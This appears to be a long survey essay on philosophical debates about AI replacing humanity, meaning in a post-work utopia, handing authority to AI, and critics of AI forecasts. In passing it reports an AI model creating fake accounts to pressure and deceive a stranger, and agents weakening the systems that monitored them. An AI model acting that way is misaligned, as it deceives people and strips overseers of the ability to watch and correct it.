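The American philosopher Derek Shiller makes a moral argument that does not depend on what will happen anyway. In a 2017 paper, Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, concludes that we should one day engineer our own extinction. The argument runs roughly like this:

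1. We will be able to create artificial minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to leave out our ailments and vices, so that these minds have much better lives than ours.
3. The land, energy and materials that support humans could support more well-being if we used them for artificial minds.
4. We should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this costs us comparatively little, even if it changes who will exist.
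5. Humanity could come to an end at comparatively little cost to the people then alive.

Shiller imagines each generation choosing to have fewer human children and more artificial ones, until the last people grow old among their artificial descendants. He does not want anybody to die early or lose the right to have children, and he leaves open whether it would be wrong to refuse such a transition.

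Shiller's argument depends most on the claim that the machines would be conscious, which he says he is assuming. If it is false, replacement would leave a planet of machines that experience nothing. Suppose that a machine's life would be five times as good as a human's if the machine were conscious, and worth nothing otherwise. Then replacement would have the higher expected value whenever the chance of consciousness was above 20 percent. But extinction is permanent, and we might learn more about consciousness by waiting, so it would be reckless to act on odds like those. Chalmers's argument gives the claim only limited support, because it is about systems that copy the organisation of a brain, and today's AI systems are organised quite differently. The digital minds most likely to be conscious are therefore those that copy a brain, and these seem likely to arrive last.

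Shiller also expects that avoiding giving machines our vices will be fairly easy. That looks optimistic after 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a stranger. Companies train AI on human writing, which records most of our vices in detail. The problem may have a solution, but Shiller's argument depends on there being one.

The principle about future generations is harder to reject. Most people think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain, even if the victims would never have been born otherwise. Shiller argues that if it is wrong to make the future worse in such cases, we also have reason to make it better. This seems right, but we don't normally think that parents must have whichever child would be happiest. If a couple could instead spend their money helping strangers raise a happier child, we wouldn't blame them for having their own. Shiller compares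 attachment to our species to racial bias, but it could equally resemble a parent's love, which is partial without usually being a prejudice.

That attachment also affects how much we would lose by dying out. Shiller counts mainly the comfort of the last generation, but many people care whether humanity continues and would see its end as an enormous loss. John Danaher offers a partial answer in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, where he argues that artificial offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because lives like ours would then continue in the universe after we die. That might satisfy someone who mainly wants mathematics or music to continue. But his argument supports having artificial descendants, which we could do without dying out.

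The claim about resources seems the weakest. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Machines that do not need air or food could use some of the rest, so they would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth to humans. Shiller would allow a token number of people to remain for the sake of diversity, and in a civilisation that used the whole solar system, that number could be eight billion.

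Shiller also considers the transhumanist alternative of improving humans instead of replacing them, but argues that designing a good mind from scratch is probably easier than repairing ours. That may be true, but improvement benefits people who already exist. On a person-affecting view, replacement benefits nobody, because the machines would lose nothing if we never built them. He concedes that readers may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, several of which could reasonably be rejected.

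### Pro-extinctionism

Torres calls the wish for machines to succeed us "pro-extinctionism", and the attempt to replace biological people with digital ones "digital eugenics". Earlier eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate others, whereas those who want digital successors want a new species to take over from all of us. The comparison is unfair to Shiller, who rules out force, but fairer to those who would build the new species without asking anyone.

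It is unclear how many people hold such views. Torres cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he has met many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity. In June 2025 the market researcher Daniel Faggella held a symposium on a "worthy successor" to humanity in a San Francisco mansion. These are anecdotes, but some of these people are powerful. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that in October 2026 Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us, although he has also backed brain implants to help people keep up.

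Torres applies the label widely, even to people like Yudkowsky, because they still hope for a future of digital posthumans. Whether this amounts to extinction depends on whether uploading preserves a person or only makes a copy. If it preserves them, those who choose it have only changed what they are made of. If it only makes a copy, Yudkowsky's preferred future could also end with no humans in it, though he would not see it that way.

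Torres also objects that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want AI to take over, and that advocates of a takeover have not thought about how everyone else would react. The share is a guess, but the objection does not depend on an exact number. Häggström asked for the consent of a solid majority before anyone builds superintelligence, and it is hard to see why replacing humanity should require less.

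### The dispute of November 2026

Machines could rule people without replacing them. This possibility became the subject of a public dispute on 25 November 2026, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). According to Mills's sources, some Anthropic employees think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and this view is common inside the company. These employees reason from examples like self-driving cars, where insisting on a human driver leads to avoidable deaths once the machine is clearly safer.

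Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that we would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

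Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. He wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

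Those remarks are mostly compatible with the denial, since an AI that drives a car or runs a safety system is not governing anyone. Williams (2026) still doubts the denial, arguing in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Williams also cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate, which is not based on a survey, that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with someone at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule us. He did not want this, but he thought the only alternative once superintelligence existed was that everyone would die.

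Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks this resignation is typical. In a Harvard lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry accept a future in which AI sidelines humans because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball works for a competitor of Anthropic, but his point applies to OpenAI too. Believing that nobody can prevent such a future discourages people from trying.

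Amodei's distinction is clear for cars and for parliaments, but much of government lies in between. Choosing who gets a donated kidney, setting interest rates and deciding which prisoners to release are all tasks. A minister who cannot check an AI's advice, and whose predecessors did badly whenever they ignored it, will tend to approve whatever it recommends. If enough officials do the same, AI will govern in practice, even though each official handed over only a task.

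## Whether life would keep its purpose if technology solved our problems

Even if AI stayed under democratic control, doctors could cure old age and every disease, and everybody shared the benefits, people might have nothing left to do that mattered. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" world, in which no practical purpose requires human effort, and tries to work out what would make life worth living there.

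### Losing work and losing the need for effort

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes worried that once people no longer had to struggle for a living, mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". According to the philosopher Matthew Hammerton's review of the book (2024), Bostrom calls this shallow redundancy and considers it the easier part of the problem. Bostrom's solution is a culture that teaches people to use their leisure well, through friendship, art, sport and hobbies.

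That culture would have to replace satisfying work as well as dull work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares how easily machines could take over various jobs with how satisfying and meaningful people find them. In data from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be the least satisfying. By 2023 this was no longer true, because language models also threaten the work of teachers and therapists.

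Deep redundancy also removes the practical reasons for what people do in their free time. A retired man might hike to stay fit and study Spanish to talk to his neighbours. In the world Bostrom imagines, tiny robots could condition his muscles while he slept, and an AI could edit his brain so that he woke up speaking Spanish. He could still hike and study for pleasure, but he would no longer need to.

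Nick Bostrom says in an interview that learning would probably keep its purpose for longer than most jobs (Bi, 2025, *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*). To install a language in someone's brain, he explains, a machine would have to read millions or even trillions of connections, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging anything else. Bostrom thinks this would take a mature superintelligence.

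### Raising a child

Shallow redundancy would be good for most parents, who would have more time for their children. Deep redundancy is more troubling. If a machine were better than any parent at changing nappies, teaching and comforting a child, a father who insisted on doing these things himself would give his daughter worse care.

Bostrom replies that a relationship between two particular people has a value of its own. If a perfect robot copy secretly took the father's place, the girl might never notice, but she would still have lost him. This seems right, and parents already act on it. Most let a teacher explain algebra because the teacher is better at it, but they would not send a stranger to their daughter's birthday party in their place, even a more entertaining one.

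The reply works best for relationships that already exist. A baby born into Bostrom's world might form her first attachment to the machine that fed and soothed her, and the same reasoning would favour leaving her with it. To become irreplaceable to her, her parents would have to do some of the early care themselves, perhaps a little worse than the machine could. Many children would probably be glad of that later.

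### What Bostrom thinks would remain

Bostrom offers what The Independent calls "five rings of defence" against futility. The first is pleasure, which technology could make far more intense and varied than it is now. The second is the texture of experience, since someone with an enhanced mind might spend centuries appreciating music or physics that we could not follow. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning, so we cannot tell whether the exchange is good.

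Two more rings are activities that people choose for their own sake and purposes that they set themselves, as climbers do on Everest. Climbers know that a helicopter is an easier way up, and they don't feel that this makes climbing pointless. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, doubts that sport would survive so easily. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you would ever lift, a weightlifting contest would have little suspense. People with artificial bodies would be competing mainly over who had the best body. But contestants could agree to use identical bodies, and many runners with no hope of winning a marathon still enjoy running it.

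The last ring is commitment to other people. A friend may want a present that you made yourself, which a machine cannot supply. Or your grandmother may have hoped that her descendants would remember her, which only they can do. Bostrom also considers more contrived arrangements, in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb does some good. Alexander finds this gimmicky because the climber would know that her friend had created the need only to give her something to do, whereas the grandmother's wish was real.

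Some philosophers think that none of this is enough. Hammerton reports that, on Thaddeus Metz's theory, a fully meaningful life has to produce something of value. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and that people would have better opportunities for this in his utopia than they do now. An old woman who can no longer do much for her family but delights in them does seem to have a meaningful life, though she has usually spent decades being useful first. It is harder to judge the life of someone whose help nobody ever needed.

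Alexander points out that most people are not changing the world now either. But most adults are useful in modest ways. A bus driver, for example, gets hundreds of people to work and would leave them stranded if he didn't show up. Deep redundancy would end this kind of usefulness everywhere except in personal relationships.

### Danaher's utopia of games

In *Automation and Utopia is now available*, Danaher sums up his 2019 book in four propositions:

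1. Work is bad for most people most of the time, so we should hurry to automate it.
2. Automating the rest of life threatens our well-being, because it undermines achievement, distracts us and makes the world harder to understand.
3. We could respond by merging with machines to stay relevant, but this is less attractive than it looks.
4. We would do better to retreat to virtual worlds.

Kurzweil and many other transhumanists prefer the merger. Danaher rejects it partly because it would make people too dependent on technology and would keep them working, according to Dublin Review of Books' *What are we going to do?* (2019). The objection about work applies to people who enhance themselves to keep up with machines, since they would have to go on competing with them, but not to someone who enhances herself to enjoy music or play better chess.

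His own preference builds on an idea from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who argued in 1978 that people in a perfect world would spend their lives playing games. Research Outreach quotes Suits's definition of a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The easiest way to get a golf ball into a hole is to carry it there, but then you are not playing golf. Games need obstacles that nobody has a practical reason to overcome, so a machine that could overcome them would not spoil the game.

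Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) sets out the critic Yorke's objection that nobody can say what these utopian games would be like, so we cannot understand the proposal. That standard is too strict, since nobody in 1900 could have described a computer game. The philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther have a better objection in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*. They agree with Danaher that automation would leave a gap where people's achievements used to be, but do not think virtual games could fill it. A scientist who spent her life looking for a malaria vaccine wanted to save children, and winning a game about malaria would not save any. If a machine found the vaccine first, she would have to be content that the children were safe.

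### Pearce's plan to abolish suffering

David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, starts from how people feel instead of what they do. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he argued that we should use biotechnology to eliminate suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals, and predicted that this would take about a thousand years. He based his argument on the fact that people have a fairly stable normal mood. A promotion or a divorce changes their mood for a while, but most of them drift back to normal. Genes partly explain why some people are cheerful nearly all their lives and others rarely are, so Pearce proposed changing those genes.

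Pearce proposes "gradients" of well-being, in which even the worst day would be pleasant but bad days would still feel worse than good ones. He does not want everyone to feel the same bliss all the time, because people who felt equally good whatever happened would have no reason to do anything. Pain warns us of injury, and people born unable to feel it often hurt themselves badly. Pearce thinks a drop from great pleasure to mild pleasure could give the same warning.

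One real case partly supports him. In 2019 doctors described Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman in her seventies who had felt almost no pain or anxiety in her life because of a rare genetic change. She had worked as a teacher and raised children, so a lack of misery had not made her idle. But she said she often burned herself and didn't notice until she smelled burning. One patient cannot show what would happen to a whole population, and her burns suggest that a replacement for pain would have to work very well before people gave up pain itself.

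Grief is a harder case for Pearce than physical pain. If a mother felt only a little less happy than usual at her son's funeral, we might wonder whether she had loved him. Pearce could answer that people already differ greatly in how long and how deeply they grieve, and that we do not judge their love by this. Even someone who wants to keep grief has no such reason to keep chronic pain or severe depression, and Pearce's case for abolishing those is much stronger than his case for abolishing all unhappiness. His plan would also leave Bostrom's question unanswered, since people who always felt well could still wonder whether anything they did mattered.

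### Would an endless life become tedious?

The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that living for ever would be bad for us even in good circumstances. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at 42 for three hundred years. Everything now bores her and she cares about nobody, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thought we need what he called categorical desires, which give us a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. Wanting a comfortable bed is different, because it matters only if we are going to be alive anyway. He then posed a dilemma:

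1. If your character stays the same, you will eventually exhaust your categorical desires and become bored.
2. If your character changes enough to give you new ones, the person who has them will care about things that mean nothing to you now, so you have no reason to want that future.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer answered the first part by pointing out that we can repeat many pleasures, such as music and good food, without tiring of them if we space them out. Similarly, in a passage Alexander quotes, Bostrom says that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier. But tea is hardly anyone's reason for living. Friendship is a better example, since people want to keep seeing their friends and do not expect to finish doing so.

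The second part is weaker. A woman of seventy wants almost none of the things she wanted at seven, yet at seven she had good reason to want to grow up. If a person at each stage of life cares about the next, she may reasonably want to continue living without knowing what she will want in a thousand years.

Williams's argument also concerns an endless life, which transhumanists could not provide. At the death rate Bostrom assumed in his calculations about superintelligence, only about one person in a thousand would reach the age of 10,000. In *Enhancement*, Danaher makes a similar point against Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher who thinks that time is precious only because it is short. Danaher agrees that a life without limits would have nothing at stake, but replies that an extra forty years would leave time finite. Makropulos was also free to stop extending her life. Williams therefore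 gives a good reason to make sure that people with very long lives can end them, but little reason to prefer dying at eighty.

### The experience machine

The usual objection to a utopia of pleasure is a 1974 thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank and believed it was all real. Nozick expected people to refuse to use the machine, and most philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey did refuse. He concluded that we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have experiences.

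Some of the refusals may come from status quo bias. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, and to say whether they wanted to leave. About half would stay if they knew nothing about their real life, and 87 percent would stay if they were really in a maximum-security prison. Contact with reality seems to matter to people, but not above everything else, since many students would give up a life they had enjoyed to return to reality and many others would not.

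This is a serious problem for anyone who would rely on pleasure alone, but less so for Danaher, because his virtual worlds need not deceive anybody and the other players could be real people. Someone who beats a friend at online chess has really beaten her, even though no physical board exists. Danaher claims in a summary of his book that much of what we call virtual is real. Nozick's objection applies to a virtual world only to the extent that people there are mistaken about what they are doing or whom they are with.

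### What mathematicians lost

Mathematicians now have some experience of what these philosophers imagined. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of computer-checked code that no human has read through. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

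Three months earlier, Terence Tao had described the underlying problem in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Mathematicians want to solve problems, but also to understand them, train students and build a community. Tao observes that progress on any one of these goals usually brought progress on the others in the past, so mathematicians could count solved problems and ignore the differences between the goals. AI can now produce solutions without advancing the other goals. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) reports an example from Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist. When two human mathematicians found a record-breaking curve, they explained the geometry behind it. Newer records came with only equations, and Scholze said that "we didn't learn anything really".

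In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight they can share. They are right that something valuable is missing, but redefining proof does not restore it, because the Riemann hypothesis is still true and nobody else can be the first to settle it.

If mathematics were only a game, AI's growing role in it should not matter much. The Belgian mathematician Pierre Deligne, quoted in Boston Review, chose his career on learning that "one could earn one's living by playing". Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, expects mathematicians to continue for the same reason that people still play chess. But Baker is also in mourning, as are many colleagues. One of them, Josephine Yu, felt she was part of a conversation thousands of years old and is sad that machines will now dominate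 it. She seems to have lost the sense of adding to something that had a purpose beyond keeping her busy, which would be hard to replace with Danaher's games.

Others are less troubled. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), recorded at a congress in July, the mathematician Steven Strogatz asked whether mathematics would still be fun if AI did all of it much better. Akshay Venkatesh answered that people far better than he was had surrounded him when he started graduate school, and he had still been happy to spend his life on a beautiful subject. His answer is appealing, but a machine that anyone can copy might leave him nothing to discover, whereas those people left him plenty because they could not work on everything.

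Understanding is harder for AI to take over than discovery. Another panellist, Alex Kontorovich, compared a student who lets AI do the homework to someone who takes a forklift to the gym to lift the weights. The philosopher Lucas Scripter's *Meaningful Lives in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that AI cannot take over activities that transform the person who does them. That limit would hold until machines could edit brains, which Bostrom expects to be difficult even for a superintelligence. But most mathematicians are paid to teach or publish, so wanting to understand mathematics for themselves would not keep them employed.

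Scholars disagree about whether to protect work from AI. *All Play and No Work?* (2025) argues that AI would make research and art less meaningful even for people who kept doing them, and that this is a reason to slow AI's development. Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, reply that shielding jobs from AI would fail, because workers would know that their jobs existed only because of a policy and could hardly take pride in being useful.

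How much harm a delay would do depends on the work. If governments slowed medical research to keep scientists busy, patients would die so that scientists could keep their sense of purpose. In pure mathematics, a delay usually does little harm. Tao, whom Baker quotes, says that mathematicians mostly set themselves problems for what they learn by trying to solve them, and that an AI that solves one too early can leave the subject worse off. Mathematicians could therefore reasonably ask AI companies to leave some problems alone, although a company that wants to advertise its model has little reason to agree.

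## Scholars who doubt the forecasts or study the forecasters

Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion mostly concern growth, but other scholars have doubts that call for different evidence. The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to the method of arguing about technologies that nobody has. He thinks ethicists should stop starting from hypotheticals like the one in Bostrom's book about what people would do all day if technology had solved every practical problem. Katherine Hayles and Shannon Vallor object to the picture of the mind behind the forecasts, and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to the forecasters' motives. A breakthrough in AI can disprove a claim that machines would never do a certain thing, but it can't show whether Nordmann is right about method or whether the people behind the breakthrough had good motives.

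### If and then

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, describes a habit he finds throughout the ethics of enhancement. An ethicist begins a sentence with a possibility, such as stopping ageing, and ends it by telling us to prepare for it. One of his examples is the life-extension campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who said he saw no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing. Nordmann accepts that if we could stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. He objects to going from there to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, because nobody can withhold a treatment that does not exist.

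He also shows how a trend can hide the "if". In 2002 paralysed patients could spell out words through a brain–computer interface at 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 at 40 bits, or about five letters. Workshop participants thought that, at a similar rate of progress, the devices might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann suspected that they were applying Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A calculation supports his suspicion. Doubling every two years from 2006 to 2020 turns 40 bits into 5,120, or 640 letters a minute, which is about the speed of a slow talker.

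The forecast was wrong but not absurd. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed women produce 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The implants decoded the women's attempts to move their mouths rather than their thoughts, a distinction Nordmann had insisted on. That distinction became somewhat less clear in 2025, when an experiment decoded some words that patients only imagined saying. All of this work is still therapy for people who cannot speak, and healthy people are not seeking the surgery.

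Two official reports differed on how to think about such devices. In 2002 the US National Science Foundation published *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, about what might happen as nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science merged. The contributors imagined factory workers with direct links between their brains and machines, and bodies that resisted ageing. Nordmann quotes their hope that visual communication would sometimes replace speech "when speed is a priority". The editors thought the right investments could achieve any of these visions within twenty years, and that the century might end in world peace.

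A European expert group, with Nordmann as its rapporteur, answered in 2004 that it preferred engineering *for* the mind and body to engineering *of* them. For example, a railway lets people with ordinary legs travel further, while a memory implant would change the people. In Nordmann's account, the Americans thought we need technology to realise human potential, while the Europeans thought we need social innovation and public debate to realise the potential of technology.

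Twenty years later, the factory brain links and the durable bodies had not arrived. One vision on the American list, instant access to information anywhere in the world, had arrived as a telephone, which is engineering for the mind. Nordmann's broader claim that all known technology is of this kind has held up less well. Vaccines were already hard to reconcile with it, and it does not fit the case of the twin girls whose genes He Jiankui edited when they were embryos.

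Nordmann also doubts that we can form any clear idea of a better humanity. He asks whether a crowd of Gandhis and Martin Luther Kings would start fighting one another. Since nobody can say, he argues, people settle for improving one trait at a time, as engineers improve a product. This is a fair description of much writing about enhancement, but it doesn't show that the traits aren't worth improving, since a cardiologist can repair a heart without a theory of the ideal patient.

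His practical complaint is that ethicists have limited attention. While philosophers discussed machines that read thoughts, doctors were already using electrodes deep in the brain to change patients' movements and moods, and he thought those patients needed ethicists' attention more.

Defenders of speculation reply that early analysis may be the only useful kind. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can easily change a technology's course while it is new but do not yet know what it will do, and that by the time they know, it is too entrenched to change. A small chance of a terrible outcome can also justify some preparation, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Savulescu published his argument about choosing embryos in 2001, long before companies offered to score embryos for intelligence, so parents who face the choice today can read two decades of objections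 and replies.

AI is a difficult case for Nordmann's position. He criticised Bostrom for arguing that because human-level AI might exist by 2050, we ought to consider what would follow. Nordmann was right that failing to rule something out is no evidence for it, but the possibility did deserve attention. If everyone had taken his advice, there would have been even less research on AI safety when language models arrived. He also says we can recognise a reasonable extrapolation because it underwrites research that somebody is currently funding. AI now meets that test, since companies fund AGI research on an enormous scale.

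Early analysis often prepares people for a different kind of machine from the one that gets built. Writers on AI spent years on the King Midas problem, in which a machine grants a wish too literally, but language models then made that problem less pressing. The German philosopher Armin Grunwald suggests a compromise that accepts speculation as exploratory philosophy but never as applied ethics, and that requires authors to be clear about what anyone can know of the future. Bostrom's paper on when to launch superintelligence could pass as exploratory philosophy, but quoting its slogan about the harbour as advice to governments would be the kind of speculative ethics Nordmann criticised.

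### Minds without bodies

Hayles, an American literary scholar and a leading critical posthumanist, opened *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with her reaction to Moravec's robot surgeon, which moves a patient's mind into a computer one layer at a time. She asked how anyone had come to believe that a mind could leave its body and stay the same. She traced much of the belief to the 1940s, when the engineer Claude Shannon defined the information in a message by how improbable the message is. By that definition, a love letter and a string of random letters can contain the same amount of information, and the medium that carries them makes no difference. The definition suits telephone engineers, who have to transmit messages regardless of what they mean, but Hayles argued that other people then treated this simplification as a discovery about minds.

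Her history undermines the claim that a mind is obviously information and can therefore obviously be moved. Anyone who believes this needs to give a reason, such as Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one by one. But her history does not refute uploading, because the physical medium that she says information always needs could be a computer.

Some philosophers have gone further and held that intelligence itself requires a body. Language models are evidence against that view, since they prove theorems without having bodies. But they learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have indirectly acquired some of what people learn through their bodies. This evidence doesn't contradict Hayles, who argued in 2017 that some computer systems already have cognition without consciousness.

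In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) objects to calling AI "superhuman". At a conference in September 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio why he used the word for systems that lacked self-reflection, empathy and moral intelligence. She argues that solving problems faster doesn't make a machine superhuman, because people are more than problem-solvers. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI as outperforming people at most "economically valuable work", which leaves out activities such as a father reading to his daughter.

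Her objection is strongest against people who want machines to replace us, because if Shiller's artificial minds felt nothing, no test score would make up for it. It is weaker against Bengio's warning, since a machine that is "dark inside", as Vallor puts it, could still design a virus or break into a bank. She agrees with him that putting unreliable AI in charge of critical infrastructure is dangerous, but thinks he could make that case without the word.

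Vallor's 2024 description of AI as something that answered the questions people chose to ask it and made pictures and fake videos is now out of date. Two years later, Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive a stranger, though nobody had asked it to. Vallor also claims that AI feels nothing. Nobody has a test for this, so the claim has not dated in the same way, but she also states it more confidently than the evidence allows.

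In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) rejects the term itself. She argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that the scientists who coined it in the 1950s needed a name that would appeal to their funders. She lists protein prediction, chess, translation, transcription and image generation as unrelated things that share the name. Her objection was stronger when each of these needed its own program. One model can now translate, transcribe, draw and prove theorems, though protein prediction still takes a specialised system.

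In September 2026 President Trump urged the United Nations General Assembly to call frontier AI "super intelligence". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that such mythological language misdirects public concern and leads to bad law, and cites the speech as an example.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can restrict what AI may control, and they have also made the best-known case that its effects will be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they divide the path from laboratory to economy into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model speeds up only the first stage. For example, a hospital may get an excellent diagnostic program overnight and still need years to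 settle who is liable for its errors.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology, so they do not use "normal" to mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Their view should therefore not gain supporters when a new model disappoints or lose them after a breakthrough. This reasoning is consistent, but it makes the view hard to test.

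Usefully, they also made specific predictions, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They reasoned that forecasting, unlike chess, does not benefit much from enormous amounts of calculation, and that good teams with simple tools are already nearly as accurate as possible.

So far the prediction has held, but narrowly. Between January and April 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on 99 questions. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points a question, which could easily be chance, compared with 20 points in the previous contest in 2025. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters,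 people with an exceptional record of prediction. However, the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people are already close to the limit, the bots should stop improving at about this level. The prediction fails if the bots clearly outperform people over the next year or two. They also predicted that AI would not outperform people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That is harder to test because few ethics committees would approve the experiment.

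AI progress has overtaken some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other claims. They expected there would be few mental tasks on which AI outperformed people by as much as it does in chess, and research mathematics has since become one. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. That is no longer a safe description, though METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is open to dispute. They admit in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. They also wrote that controlling AI without giving it the right goals did not seem particularly hard. That looks too optimistic after a year in which agents weakened the systems that monitored them, although people stopped the attacks in July.

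Their main claim, that AI would spread slowly through the economy, has held up much better. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, has 55 percent more radiologists than it had then. Narayanan, in World Bank slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, put AI use at only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours around 2025. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In November the historian Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, still found people taking up AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

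The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think forecasters underrate this kind of friction. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they mock writers who treat AGI as if it would magically dissolve human institutions, such as courts and tax offices.

But slow spread is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first whatever kind of technology it is. People who expect an explosion also expect the economy to look fairly ordinary until shortly before it, because the important work would happen inside a few AI companies, which adopt their own models at once. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are speed limits on AI progress.

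Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals, since an attacker need not wait for an organisation to change how it works. Against misuse they rely on resilience, meaning many separate defences across society. This depends on government funding, which they concede governments have been reluctant to provide. Thompson accepts their argument about jobs but not the one about risk, which seems the right reading of the evidence of 2026.

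Critics of AI have their own objections to the word "normal", as the education writer Watters (2026) shows in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in an ideal world they would have called their essay "AI as Technology" rather than "AI as Normal Technology". But Narayanan was still defending its argument in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

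### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, whose attack on plans to replace humanity came up earlier, ask why anyone wants AGI in the first place. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper, they trace the wish to a group of ideologies with roots in Anglo-American eugenics. They coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the magazine Truthdig, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

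| Letters | Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond their biological limits |
| E | Extropianism | Max More's optimistic, individualist form of transhumanism |
| S | Singularitarianism | Superintelligence is coming, and people should help it to go well |
| C | Cosmism | Humans should merge with machines and spread through space |
| R | Rationalism | People can learn to reason much better, a project based on forums such as LessWrong |
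| EA | Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as they can |
| L | Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

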